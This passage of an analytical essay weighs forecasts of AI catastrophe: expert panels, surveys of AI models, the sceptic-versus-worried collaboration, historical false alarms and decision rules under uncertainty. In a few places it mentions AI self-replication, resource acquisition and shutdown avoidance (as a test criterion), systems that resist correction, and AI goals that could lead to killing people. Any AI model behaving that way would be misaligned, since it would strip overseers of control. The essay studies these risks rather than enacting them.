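The forecast risk for 2030 is about 12 times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress, and for the later dates it is five times as high. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever kill a tenth of humanity, since some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

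The experts also estimated the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100. The median estimate was 15% if AI progress is rapid. The institute then calculated how much of each expert's total came from AI. The median share was 67% with rapid progress and roughly 30% with slow progress, so these experts see AI as the main threat only if it becomes very capable soon. Some of those who gave AI a high share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine one without it. The share therefore depends partly on how people assign blame. If an AI system gave generals bad advice and a nuclear war followed, people could reasonably attribute the deaths to AI or to nuclear war.

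Lesser harms seem to depend much less on capability. The median expert expects Americans to report $46 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion, about 50% more, if it is rapid. Fraudsters can already do a lot with today's tools, but it is hard to see how a merely capable AI assistant would kill 800 million people.

The scenarios specify what AI can do in 2030 but not later in the century. An AI that is only an assistant in 2030 might surpass every human by 2045, and the experts' 2% estimate for 2100 has to include that possibility. The fivefold difference therefore partly reflects getting very powerful AI early instead of late. If the experts had assumed that AI would never be more than an assistant, their estimate for 2100 would presumably have been below 2%.

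### Between slow and rapid

With a third point, we could tell whether the curve is convex, so that uncertainty about capability raises the estimate, or concave, so that it lowers it. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives no catastrophe forecast for a middle scenario, but we can try to work one out. According to *Introducing LEAP*, a post about the panel, the average expert gave rapid progress by 2030 a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance. That leaves 49% for something in between. The overall risk should be the average of the risks in the three scenarios, weighted by their chances. If *m* is the risk of catastrophe by 2050 in the middle scenario, then:

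2% = (28% × 1%) + (49% × *m*) + (23% × 5%)

This makes *m* about 1.2%, well below 3%, the midpoint between the slow and rapid figures. The same calculation gives about 0.1% for 2030, where the midpoint is 0.54%, and about 4.4% for 2100, where it is 6%. All three results suggest a convex curve. Someone certain of middling progress would put the risk by 2050 at 1.2%, and allowing for slower or faster progress would raise it to 2%.

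A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* thought the post had seriously misreported the answers about the scenarios, so the weights may be wrong, but they would have to be very wrong to change the result. For *m* to be halfway between the other two figures, experts would have to think slow progress is about 50 percentage points more likely than rapid progress for the 2030 and 2050 forecasts, and 25 points more likely for the 2100 forecast.

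A more serious problem is that the calculation combines median answers to different questions, and perhaps no single expert holds that combination of views. Suppose three experts see no danger unless progress is rapid. The first gives rapid progress a 90% chance, with a 1% risk of catastrophe if it happens. The second gives 50% and 10%, and the third gives 10% and 20%. Their overall estimates are 0.9%, 5% and 2%, so the median is 2%. But multiplying the median chance of rapid progress (50%) by the median risk (10%) gives 5%. An error of that size could make a straight line look convex. To find the real shape, someone would have to do the calculation for each expert and then take the median.

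### Asking the models

The Forecasting Research Institute now puts similar questions to AI systems. Its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, which Harford describes, began in September 2026 with four leading models: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads the sources it finds, and submits a probability with a short rationale (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026). The headline forecast is the median of the four probabilities.

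On 10 September, that median was a 0.47% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. All three figures are higher than the expert panel's, and the one for 2050 is three times as high. The models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), so the choice of model made as much difference as assuming slow or rapid progress made to the median expert's forecast.

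The Forecasting Research Institute used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score, to see how the risk depends on capability. The models' median forecast for the highest score of any AI system by March 2027 was 176. Each model then assumed that the score would land at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, a level it gave a one in four chance of being exceeded. On that assumption, the forecast of catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would take it from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

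This is a much smaller change than the experts' twelvefold one, but the assumption is also much milder. AI only has to improve somewhat faster than expected for six months, whereas in the rapid scenario it matches the best humans by 2030. Determining the shape of the curve would also require a matching forecast for slower progress.

AI models have become good at forecasting ordinary events. One matched superforecasters on the institute's benchmark in July 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by an average of only 0.26 points per question in a Metaculus contest that summer. A gap that small could easily be luck, and it had been about 20 points in the spring of 2025. These results are a reason to take the models' forecasts of AI progress over the next six months seriously. They are much weaker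 support for the 6% by 2050, because nobody has been able to score a model on a question like that.

### 241 models and one answer

A much larger group of models agreed more closely. In November 2026, the psychologist Julian Kauk asked 241 models from 33 developers how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of the models gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. When 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question in an earlier survey, the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

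The models' close agreement is less impressive than it would be if they had reached their answers independently. They learn from much of the same text, which probably includes published answers to this question, and about 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk therefore thinks they probably repeat an average of what people have written, adjusted by how companies train them to behave.

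A standard formula shows how much shared errors matter. If there are *N* forecasters and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*, then averaging their answers is only as good as averaging this many independent ones:

Effective number = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) × *r*)

If the models' errors had a correlation of 0.1, the 241 models would be as informative as about ten independent forecasters, and at 0.5, as informative as two. Nobody knows the real correlation, because measuring the errors would require knowing the right answer. The study is good evidence of what people will hear if they ask a chatbot about extinction. They may conclude that experts agree on about 10%, when experts disagree enormously.

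Kauk also varied how long the models reasoned before answering. Each model gave a best estimate of the probability and a 90% confidence range for it. More reasoning hardly changed the best estimates but widened the ranges, mostly upwards. The top of the range was on average 2.7 percentage points higher with maximum reasoning than with medium reasoning, and 1.5 points lower with none. This is odd if the best estimate is meant to be a credence, because someone who takes higher values more seriously than before should usually raise their credence. Perhaps the models report a typical value instead, or produce the estimate and the range without making them consistent.

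More expensive models gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Price is a rough guide to capability, so more capable models may tend to give higher estimates. However, newer models' estimates were no higher than those of older models, although they were closer together. The price comparison also concerns the capability of the forecaster, not the capability that the forecaster expects AI to reach.

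### Assuming the same capability

If people disagreed about AI risk only because they expected different levels of capability, their estimates should converge once they all assumed the same level. The institute tried this after its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022, the one in which few people changed their minds. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various risks. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the results on AI with the institute, gives these medians:

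| Outcome caused by AI | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people survive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The superforecasters put the chance of nuclear weapons causing a catastrophe by 2100 at 4%, about twice the chance they gave AI. But they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Their ranking of the two threats therefore depends on whether the question is about the death of a tenth of humanity or of nearly everyone.

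After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that by 2070 AI would be able to replace human labour cheaply and completely, or to transform the world as profoundly. Under this assumption, the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who answered, and from 2% to 6% among the experts. The experts' median had been about nine times the superforecasters', and was still six times as high under the assumption.

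Superforecasters have recently underestimated AI progress more than experts have, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. That is a reason to correct their expectations about capability, but the correction would not bring their risk estimates into line with the experts'. Even when superforecasters assumed such AI would exist, they put the risk at 1%, half the experts' estimate without that assumption.

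### The 22 who kept disagreeing

In April and May 2023, the institute tried to find out what else divided the two camps. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to identify evidence that would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The worried participants were AI safety researchers and other specialists, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

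The participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so a permanent loss of control that left most people alive would not count. The median estimate fell from 25% to 20% among the worried participants and rose from 0.1% to 0.12% among the sceptics. Outside events caused part of this small convergence, since three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates credited how governments and the public had responded to AI that spring. The institute chose these people because they disagreed, so their estimates don't show how common either view is.

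The two groups expected almost the same thing on one measure of capability. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median worried participant gave 88%. If all the danger came from AI of that kind, the worried group's 20% would imply a risk of about 23% once it exists, and the sceptics' 0.12% would imply about 0.13%. (These figures also combine medians, but the gap is far too wide for that to explain it.)

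However, the two groups expected very different things to happen after that. The worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics argued that a long tail of important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might choose not to use powerful AI widely. So their large disagreement about capability concerns how quickly AI goes from outperforming people at most cognitive work to having more power than people do.

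Timing also accounts for much of the disagreement about a wider set of bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in human well-being. The worried group put the total chance of these outcomes over a thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%.

| When a bad outcome happens | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
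| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |

Many sceptics still worry about AI. One considered a 1% risk high, and another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity would die.

### What evidence would change their minds

Participants looked for events that might happen by 2030 and would bring the two groups' forecasts closer. The best question they found was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. For the median pair of opponents, the answer would on average narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about one point, or 5%. Most of that would come from the worried participant lowering their forecast slightly if the testers did not find these abilities. The sceptics could not expect to move far, because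 by Carlsmith's limit someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can expect at most a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%.

If the testers did find these abilities, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold, to 1%. The median worried participant's estimate would be 25%, so the two groups would still disagree widely even with the same evidence of dangerous abilities. Some worried participants said this result would reassure them, because it would show that testers could detect such abilities in time.

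People also disagreed about what rapid economic growth would imply about the risk. The worried group gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the sceptics gave 2%. Of the 22 participants, ten thought such growth would be a sign of higher risk, eight of lower risk, and four of neither. Some reasoned that AI useful enough to produce such growth would be powerful enough to be dangerous. Others thought that people could get so much useful work out of AI only if they had learned to control it. One worried participant pointed out that humanity would also have survived that year, which would itself be good news. The eight who saw growth as a sign of lower risk thought that risk falls once AI is both very capable and visibly under control, so their views don't fit a simple curve in which risk keeps rising with capability.

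Rosenberg and colleagues think much of the remaining gap comes from different beliefs about AI systems' goals. The worried participants thought a sufficiently advanced system would very likely develop goals that would lead it to kill people, deliberately or as a side effect. The sceptics agreed that this was possible but saw no good reason to think such goals were more likely than others. They also thought that killing everyone would be hard even for an advanced AI, and that people would respond well to early signs of danger.

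Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main cause of the disagreement, because each group could summarise most of the other's arguments. But a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's account of the project noticed that the sceptics' summary of the case for concern left out the worried group's first argument, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics' own first argument was that many things must go wrong for humanity to die out. The two groups were multiplying the probabilities in different chains, which is also how Cappelen and colleagues' four layers differ from Bates's six steps.

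The groups also differed in how they treated evidence. Sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments about the future. The worried group started from the fact that humans have driven less intelligent species to extinction. Another commenter thought the worried group might rely on theory simply because it was predicting a break with history, which requires explaining why the future will be different. A third replied that this doesn't make long arguments about the future any more reliable, and that the arguments' failure to persuade good forecasters counts against them.

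For each group, the most informative event by 2030 would be people it already trusted changing their minds. The median sceptic's estimate would rise to 1% if superforecasters came to put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more. The median worried participant's estimate would fall to 6% if three of five named alignment researchers halved theirs, but that would not change the median sceptic's estimate.

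## Whether learning more has raised or lowered past alarms

Garfinkel thinks that someone who came to understand a suspected threat to humanity would have about a 90% chance of becoming less worried about it. Past alarms are a rough test of this. Worry fell in four well-known cases, for quite different reasons, but ozone loss turned out to be worse than scientists had calculated.

### Four alarms that faded

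In the summer of 1942, physicists met in Berkeley to discuss how to build an atomic bomb. Edward Teller suggested that the explosion might be hot enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air, and that the heat from this fusion might set off more until the whole atmosphere had burned. Nobody had produced such temperatures on Earth, and physicists had few measurements of how readily nitrogen nuclei react. Hans Bethe soon found mistaken assumptions in Teller's calculation. Teller and two colleagues later calculated that the reaction would die out because the hot air would lose energy as radiation faster than fusion could supply it. In their report, dated August 1946, a year after the first bomb test, they still recommended more work because the experimental evidence was thin. Calculation had removed most of the worry, and hundreds of later atmospheric tests agreed with the result. However, the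 designers of Castle Bravo also relied on a fusion calculation, and it turned out to be wrong.

The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. The world then had about 3.5 billion people, and the population was growing by about 2% a year, fast enough to double in 35 years. Ehrlich could not know how fast harvests would rise or birth rates would fall, and both changed faster than he expected. Indian farmers planted new varieties of wheat and raised their harvest from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970. Women worldwide now have a little over two children on average, compared with about five in the 1960s. The population has more than doubled, and famines have killed far fewer people than he predicted. This is partly because people, including the plant breeders, took the problem seriously.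 Other responses did great harm, such as India's sterilisation of millions of people in the mid-1970s, many under pressure from officials.

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. They usually put the combined DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Some feared that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus would escape and spread cancer. In 1974 Paul Berg and other leading biologists asked colleagues to stop the riskiest experiments, and in February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California to agree on precautions for resuming them. They didn't know whether the laboratory strain could survive in people or whether viral genes inside it could infect an animal. Later tests suggested that the strain did poorly in the gut, and that bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus hardly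 ever infected mice. American authorities began relaxing the rules in 1979.

Worry about engineered organisms has since returned, now as a fear of engineered pandemics. Ord puts the existential risk from them at 1 in 30, far above his estimate for nuclear war, because biologists can do much more than they could in 1975 and someone might misuse those skills. The experiments of the 1970s showed that particular techniques were safer than people had feared, but they couldn't test techniques that hadn't been invented yet.

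The fear of self-replicating nanomachines comes from *Engines of Creation* (1986) by Eric Drexler, who imagined microscopic machines that build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. If some escaped, they might turn all living things into more machines, known as "grey goo". Nobody knew whether chemistry allowed such machines. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that it didn't, because a machine's "fingers" would be too thick and too sticky to put single atoms in place. Drexler disagreed, but in 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued that factories wouldn't need machines that could copy themselves in the wild, so nobody was likely to make grey goo by accident.

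Most people have stopped worrying about grey goo, although no experiment has shown that it is impossible. This fits Garfinkel's argument less well than the other cases, because he would expect people to keep worrying about a hazard that nobody can study. The worry may have faded partly because nobody has built the self-replicating machines. AI, however, arrived sooner than most people expected.

### The ozone layer

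In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans. They calculated that CFCs would rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that protects living things from ultraviolet light. Nobody had observed any ozone loss, and forecasts depended on the speeds of dozens of chemical reactions. As chemists measured those speeds more accurately, the US National Academy of Sciences changed its estimate of the eventual loss from about 7% in 1976 to 16.5% in 1979, then to between 5% and 9% in 1982, and to between 2% and 4% in 1984.

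In 1985 researchers from the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels above their station had fallen by about a third. The software that processed NASA's satellite data had been flagging such low readings as probable errors. Models of ozone loss had left out reactions on the surfaces of ice particles in polar clouds, which free chlorine much faster than reactions between gases. In 1987 governments agreed to limit CFCs, and they later agreed to phase them out.

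By 1984, better knowledge of the reactions chemists had studied had made official estimates of ozone loss more reassuring, but most of the damage over Antarctica depended on reactions the estimates left out. Ord and colleagues' warning that a reassuring figure holds only if its model is adequate applies to these estimates as well as to the collider.

These cases were chosen because they are famous, not at random, so four alarms out of five can't be taken as a general rate. The ozone case shows that more research can mislead people for a while, but it isn't an example of a confirmed existential threat, because ozone loss never looked likely to cause human extinction.

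### Eighty-eight supposed false alarms

Hansen and Tickner (2013), in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, looked at many more cases, 88 in all, that somebody had called over-regulation. Their review is a chapter in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, which mostly describes dangers that people ignored for too long. For an earlier volume, the editors had invited industry representatives to submit examples of precautions that proved unnecessary but received no suitable ones, so Hansen and Tickner found their cases by searching the literature and interviewing experts.

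A case counted as a false alarm only if a government had acted against the suspected risk and scientists later had at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the activity did not pose it. To judge the science, the researchers used reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization where these existed, then national agencies, then journal articles.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
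|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| Scientists had not settled the question | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| Governments never regulated | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing the risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other three false alarms were about saccharin, irradiated food and a maize disease. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced and is no reason to avoid warranted precautions.

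Their definition suits a study of regulation, but it is less useful for judging whether learning reduces worry. Large studies found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism, which should have ended that fear, yet the case does not count as a false alarm because no government restricted the vaccine. Counting all 11 unregulated alarms as false would raise the number of false alarms from 4 to 15, against 28 real risks. But that would overcount false alarms, since one of the 11 is the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women. The 32 unsettled cases could also change the balance completely.

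Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the criteria in an earlier version of the study could class even nonexistent risks as real. For example, it treated deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and ambiguous statistical links as proven causes. The objection has some basis, because the 28 risks that the study classes as real include the flavouring monosodium glutamate, which food regulators generally consider safe. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

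A risk can also be real but less severe than people feared. Acid rain counts as real because it damaged some sensitive forests, especially high-altitude spruce and fir, but the American research programme on it found that most forests were not known to have been harmed. Someone who had feared the loss of whole forests could reasonably have worried less after learning this. Garfinkel's prediction is about whether a hazard might end humanity, and few hazards on the list ever looked capable of that. The review is good evidence that a danger shouldn't be dismissed just because people called it a false alarm, but it provides little evidence about how often close study confirms existential fears.

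The swine flu alarm was sensible but wrong. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a flu virus similar to the one that killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. One of the soldiers died. The outbreak fitted several theories. Some scientists thought major flu epidemics came every eleven years, which made 1977 look dangerous, and others thought deadly strains came back after sixty or seventy years. No new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate all 200 million or so Americans.

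A British experiment then gave some reason for relief. Researchers infected six volunteers with the virus, and only four had even minor symptoms. The programme went ahead and reached 40 million people before the government suspended it in December, after reports of 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The epidemic never came, but Hansen and Tickner still don't think the decision was obviously wrong on the evidence available in 1976. The mistake was easy to recognise because the flu season ended within months, whereas forecasts of AI catastrophe by 2100 will not be checked as quickly.

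### Why the record looks reassuring

Human history could not record human extinction, because nobody would survive to write it. If a thousand planets each faced ten new hazards, and each hazard had a 10% chance of killing everyone on the planet, about 349 planets would survive. Historians on those planets would find ten past alarms and no extinctions, and so would historians on planets where each hazard had only a 0.1% chance of killing everyone. A planet is more likely to survive if its hazards are small, so survival may be some evidence of safety, but philosophers disagree about how much.

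This problem affects some kinds of evidence more than others. The calculation that hot air loses energy too fast to keep burning doesn't depend on anyone having survived a bomb test. People also survive smaller disasters, such as epidemics, industrial accidents and attacks that kill thousands, and can learn from them. If AI is more likely to cause small disasters before a large one, the number of small ones should help in estimating the risk of a large one, but it wouldn't help if the first serious failure would also be the last, as Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

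Precautions distort the record too, because a danger that people prevented can look as if it never existed. In the late 1970s, American regulators learned that nitrites in cured meat can form chemicals that cause cancer. They didn't ban nitrites, which also prevent botulism, but they lowered the permitted amount and required producers to add a form of vitamin C or a similar chemical. Within a year after monitoring began, nearly all bacon had no detectable amounts of the harmful chemicals. Critics later listed nitrites among the greatest unfounded scares of recent times, as Hansen and Tickner recount.

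Suppose that five out of ten alarms are about real dangers and that precautions prevent four of the five disasters. Later observers will see one disaster and nine alarms with no disaster, and may conclude that alarms are wrong 90% of the time when the true figure is 50%. Similarly, if companies and governments prevented an AI catastrophe, sceptics could argue that the danger had never been real, and it would be hard to prove them wrong.

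### AI progress has surprised forecasters

The clearest lesson about AI since 2022 has been about its capabilities. Some questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament now have answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) compares the forecasts with what happened. The table shows the probability each group gave to the result AI systems achieved.

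| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |

On average, superforecasters gave these results a 9.7% chance and experts gave them 24.6%. But forecasters overestimated progress in some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines did.

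Suppose someone had trusted superforecasters and experts equally on AI progress. After the Olympiad result alone, that person should give the experts about 79% of their trust, because the experts had thought the result nearly four times as likely as the superforecasters had. Treating all four results as independent evidence would raise the odds in the experts' favor to about 65 to 1, which is too high because the same improvement in language models lies behind all four.

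The experts' record so far gives little reason to trust their higher estimates of catastrophe. When the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy with their views on long-term risks, it found correlations close to zero. The test is limited, because only 38 of the 172 questions had answers and many of those were about other subjects. On those 38, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual participants also failed to beat a simple rule that extended existing trends, so the tournament hasn't identified any group whose record would justify relying on its figures for 2100.

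More recent forecasts have also been too slow. In October 2026, Todd scored his own and other people's predictions. In August 2025 he had expected AI to solve 32% of the problems in FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It solved 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. In December 2024, the median answer from more than a thousand AI researchers was that AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, 28 years before that date, though confirming the result could take several years. By October it had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. Experts surveyed in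 2025 had disagreed widely about whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter gave an 81% chance and another quarter gave only 30%, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

Todd found that the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and that *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, was among the most accurate forecasts. Events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as it described. AI kills almost everyone in one of the scenario's two endings, but the accuracy of the early part is not much evidence for the ending. The early part depends on how fast AI improves, while the ending also depends on what goals AI systems have and whether people can control the systems.

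Forecasters did much better on how AI would affect the wider world. Most expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd says they were right. This is only weak reassurance about catastrophe, because an AI system could be dangerous without first raising GDP. But it shows that people can badly misjudge what AI will be able to do and still correctly predict its consequences over the next year or two.

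### Whether estimates of catastrophe rose too

If people had mainly been unsure about AI's capabilities, their estimates of catastrophe should have changed as AI improved. The longest series of answers comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which was run in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2022 and 2023 surveys included the question about extinction or permanent disempowerment that Kauk later put to AI models, and the median answer was 5% both times.

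During the same year, which included the release of ChatGPT, researchers came to expect highly capable AI much sooner. Their median date for an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers moved from 2060 to 2047. But the typical researcher's estimate of the danger stayed the same.

The two answers might not move together because the question about extinction had no deadline. Someone who was already sure that AI would eventually surpass humans could come to expect this 13 years sooner without changing their estimate of the overall risk. They should change that estimate only if they thought an earlier arrival was more dangerous, for example because it left less time to prepare, or if they had learned something about what such AI would do.

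News about AI capabilities can also raise an estimate only so far. If Ord became certain that AI able to outperform humans would arrive this century, but learned nothing new about how dangerous it was, his estimate would double to about 1 in 5. If the superforecasters in the tournament's follow-up became certain that very powerful AI would arrive, their estimate of the chance of extinction would rise to only about 1%. Any larger increase would require evidence that AI is more dangerous than they had assumed, such as evidence that capable systems resist correction and that developers cannot stop them.

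The median can also miss changes in opinion, partly because people tend to answer in round numbers. Many researchers could raise their estimates from 10% to 20% without changing a median of 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes that the mean answer in 2023 was 16.2%, more than three times the median, because some of the 1,321 people who answered the question gave very high figures.

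The wording of questions also affects the answers. In the 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the question. Their median date for machines to be able to do every *occupation* was 2116, 69 years later than their date for every *task*. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions assumed the viewpoint of people who fear extinction. Of the roughly 20,000 researchers invited, 2,778 took part. If people like Dietterich tended to stay away, the estimates of risk would be too high. But the wording and the invitations changed less between 2022 and 2023 than they differ between unrelated surveys, so the comparison over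 that year is still useful.

Other surveys are harder to place in the series. Before an event on AI risk at Harvard in 2026, the audience's median estimate was between 40% and 60%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes much of the difference from the researchers' 5% to who chose to attend and to changes in the question, so the difference doesn't show that estimates rose tenfold. The median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was lower in the 2026 expert panel (5%) than among the AI experts in the 2022 tournament (12%), but these were also different people. To learn whether better AI has changed people's minds, someone would have to ask the same people the same question again.

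Two surveys asked researchers about their worries without asking for a probability. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI, and answers that the survey "suggests not". A person can think extinction has a 5% chance and still name misinformation as the main concern, perhaps because it is already happening. Sandle's (2026) *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* reports that more than half of the researchers in the other survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. That suggests serious unease, but someone could want a slower pace because of unemployment or a modest risk of disaster, so it doesn't show that researchers' estimates of catastrophe have gone up.

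### A mathematician reconsiders

Timothy Gowers says that until recently he worried more about climate change than about extinction from AI. In an unreleased three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, recorded in January 2025, he argued mainly that AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill everyone. He now regards his arguments from that period as the most basic kind, which occur to people when they first think about the subject and already have well-known replies.

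In 2026 Jacob Tsimerman, who had just received a Fields Medal, gave up mathematical research to work on AI safety. He asked Gowers to join the scientific advisory panel of his new Mathematical AI Safety Institute. Gowers agreed because he didn't know how worried he ought to be, and decided to read more. He had been avoiding the subject, partly because he feared what he might have to do if he came to believe there was, say, a 30% chance that AI would kill everyone within five years. He wondered whether he could then face his young grandson without making a big effort to reduce the risk. He read Yudkowsky and Soares's book within 24 hours and found it better than the reviews had suggested. He also learned disturbing details of an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

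Gowers says he is far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular position, but he hopes to encourage people to take the problem more seriously. His account supports titotal's suggestion that some people keep their estimates low by avoiding alarming information. If many people do this, learning more would tend to worry them more, because they have so far looked mainly at reassuring information.

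It also shows how different kinds of learning can get mixed together. Gowers learned about what AI can do from a new mathematical result, and something about how AI behaves when people lose track of it from an incident. He also read a book whose arguments he could have read before either happened. Only the result and the incident are new evidence about AI. The arguments could still be a good reason for him to change his mind, since he hadn't considered them properly before, but a reader who already knew them should not become more worried just because Gowers has now read them.

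## What to do about a capability that cannot be ruled out

Gowers agreed to help a safety institute before settling on an estimate of the risk. Companies and governments also often have to act before they know what an AI system can do. Uncertainty can then change which action is best even if it doesn't change the probability of harm.

Suppose two companies each have a new AI system with a 10% chance of being dangerous. Releasing it would bring a gain of 10 if it is harmless and a loss of 50 if it is dangerous. The expected gain from releasing it is 9 minus 5, or 4, compared with zero from not releasing it. The first company has no way to learn more, so by this calculation it should go ahead. The second could accept a loss of 1 to run a test that would settle the question. It would then release the system only if it was harmless, for an expected gain of 9 minus 1, or 8. The second company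 therefore has a reason to wait, even though its estimate of the danger is the same as the first company's.

In practice, tests rarely settle whether an AI system has a capability, and evidence often arrives late. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting problem for policymakers the "evidence dilemma". Those who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report recommends no particular policy. People who do recommend one usually rely on one of four rules: maximise expected value, prepare for the worst case, wait and learn, or choose measures that help under many possible futures.

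### Maximising expected value

The calculation for the two companies used the first rule, which is to pick the option with the highest expected value. Expected value works like expected harm but also counts AI's benefits. An unlikely disaster can still dominate the total if it is large enough.

The main objection is that someone has to supply the probabilities, and Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can justify one for AI catastrophe. But an analyst who leaves the catastrophe out in effect gives it a probability of zero. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, warns that ignoring such outcomes could seriously skew the assessment of a regulation.

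Another problem, which Narayanan and Kapoor raise in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), is that people may not know whether a policy would raise or lower the risk. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 5%. A licensing law would cut it to 4% if it kept dangerous systems away from reckless people, but raise it to 7% if it left everyone dependent on a few companies with the same weaknesses. The law reduces the overall risk only if it is more than two-thirds likely to work as intended. A government could not decide whether to pass it from the 5% estimate alone, even if that estimate were perfectly reliable. Dropping expected value doesn't remove this difficulty, because anyone choosing a policy by its results has to predict them.

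### Preparing for the worst case

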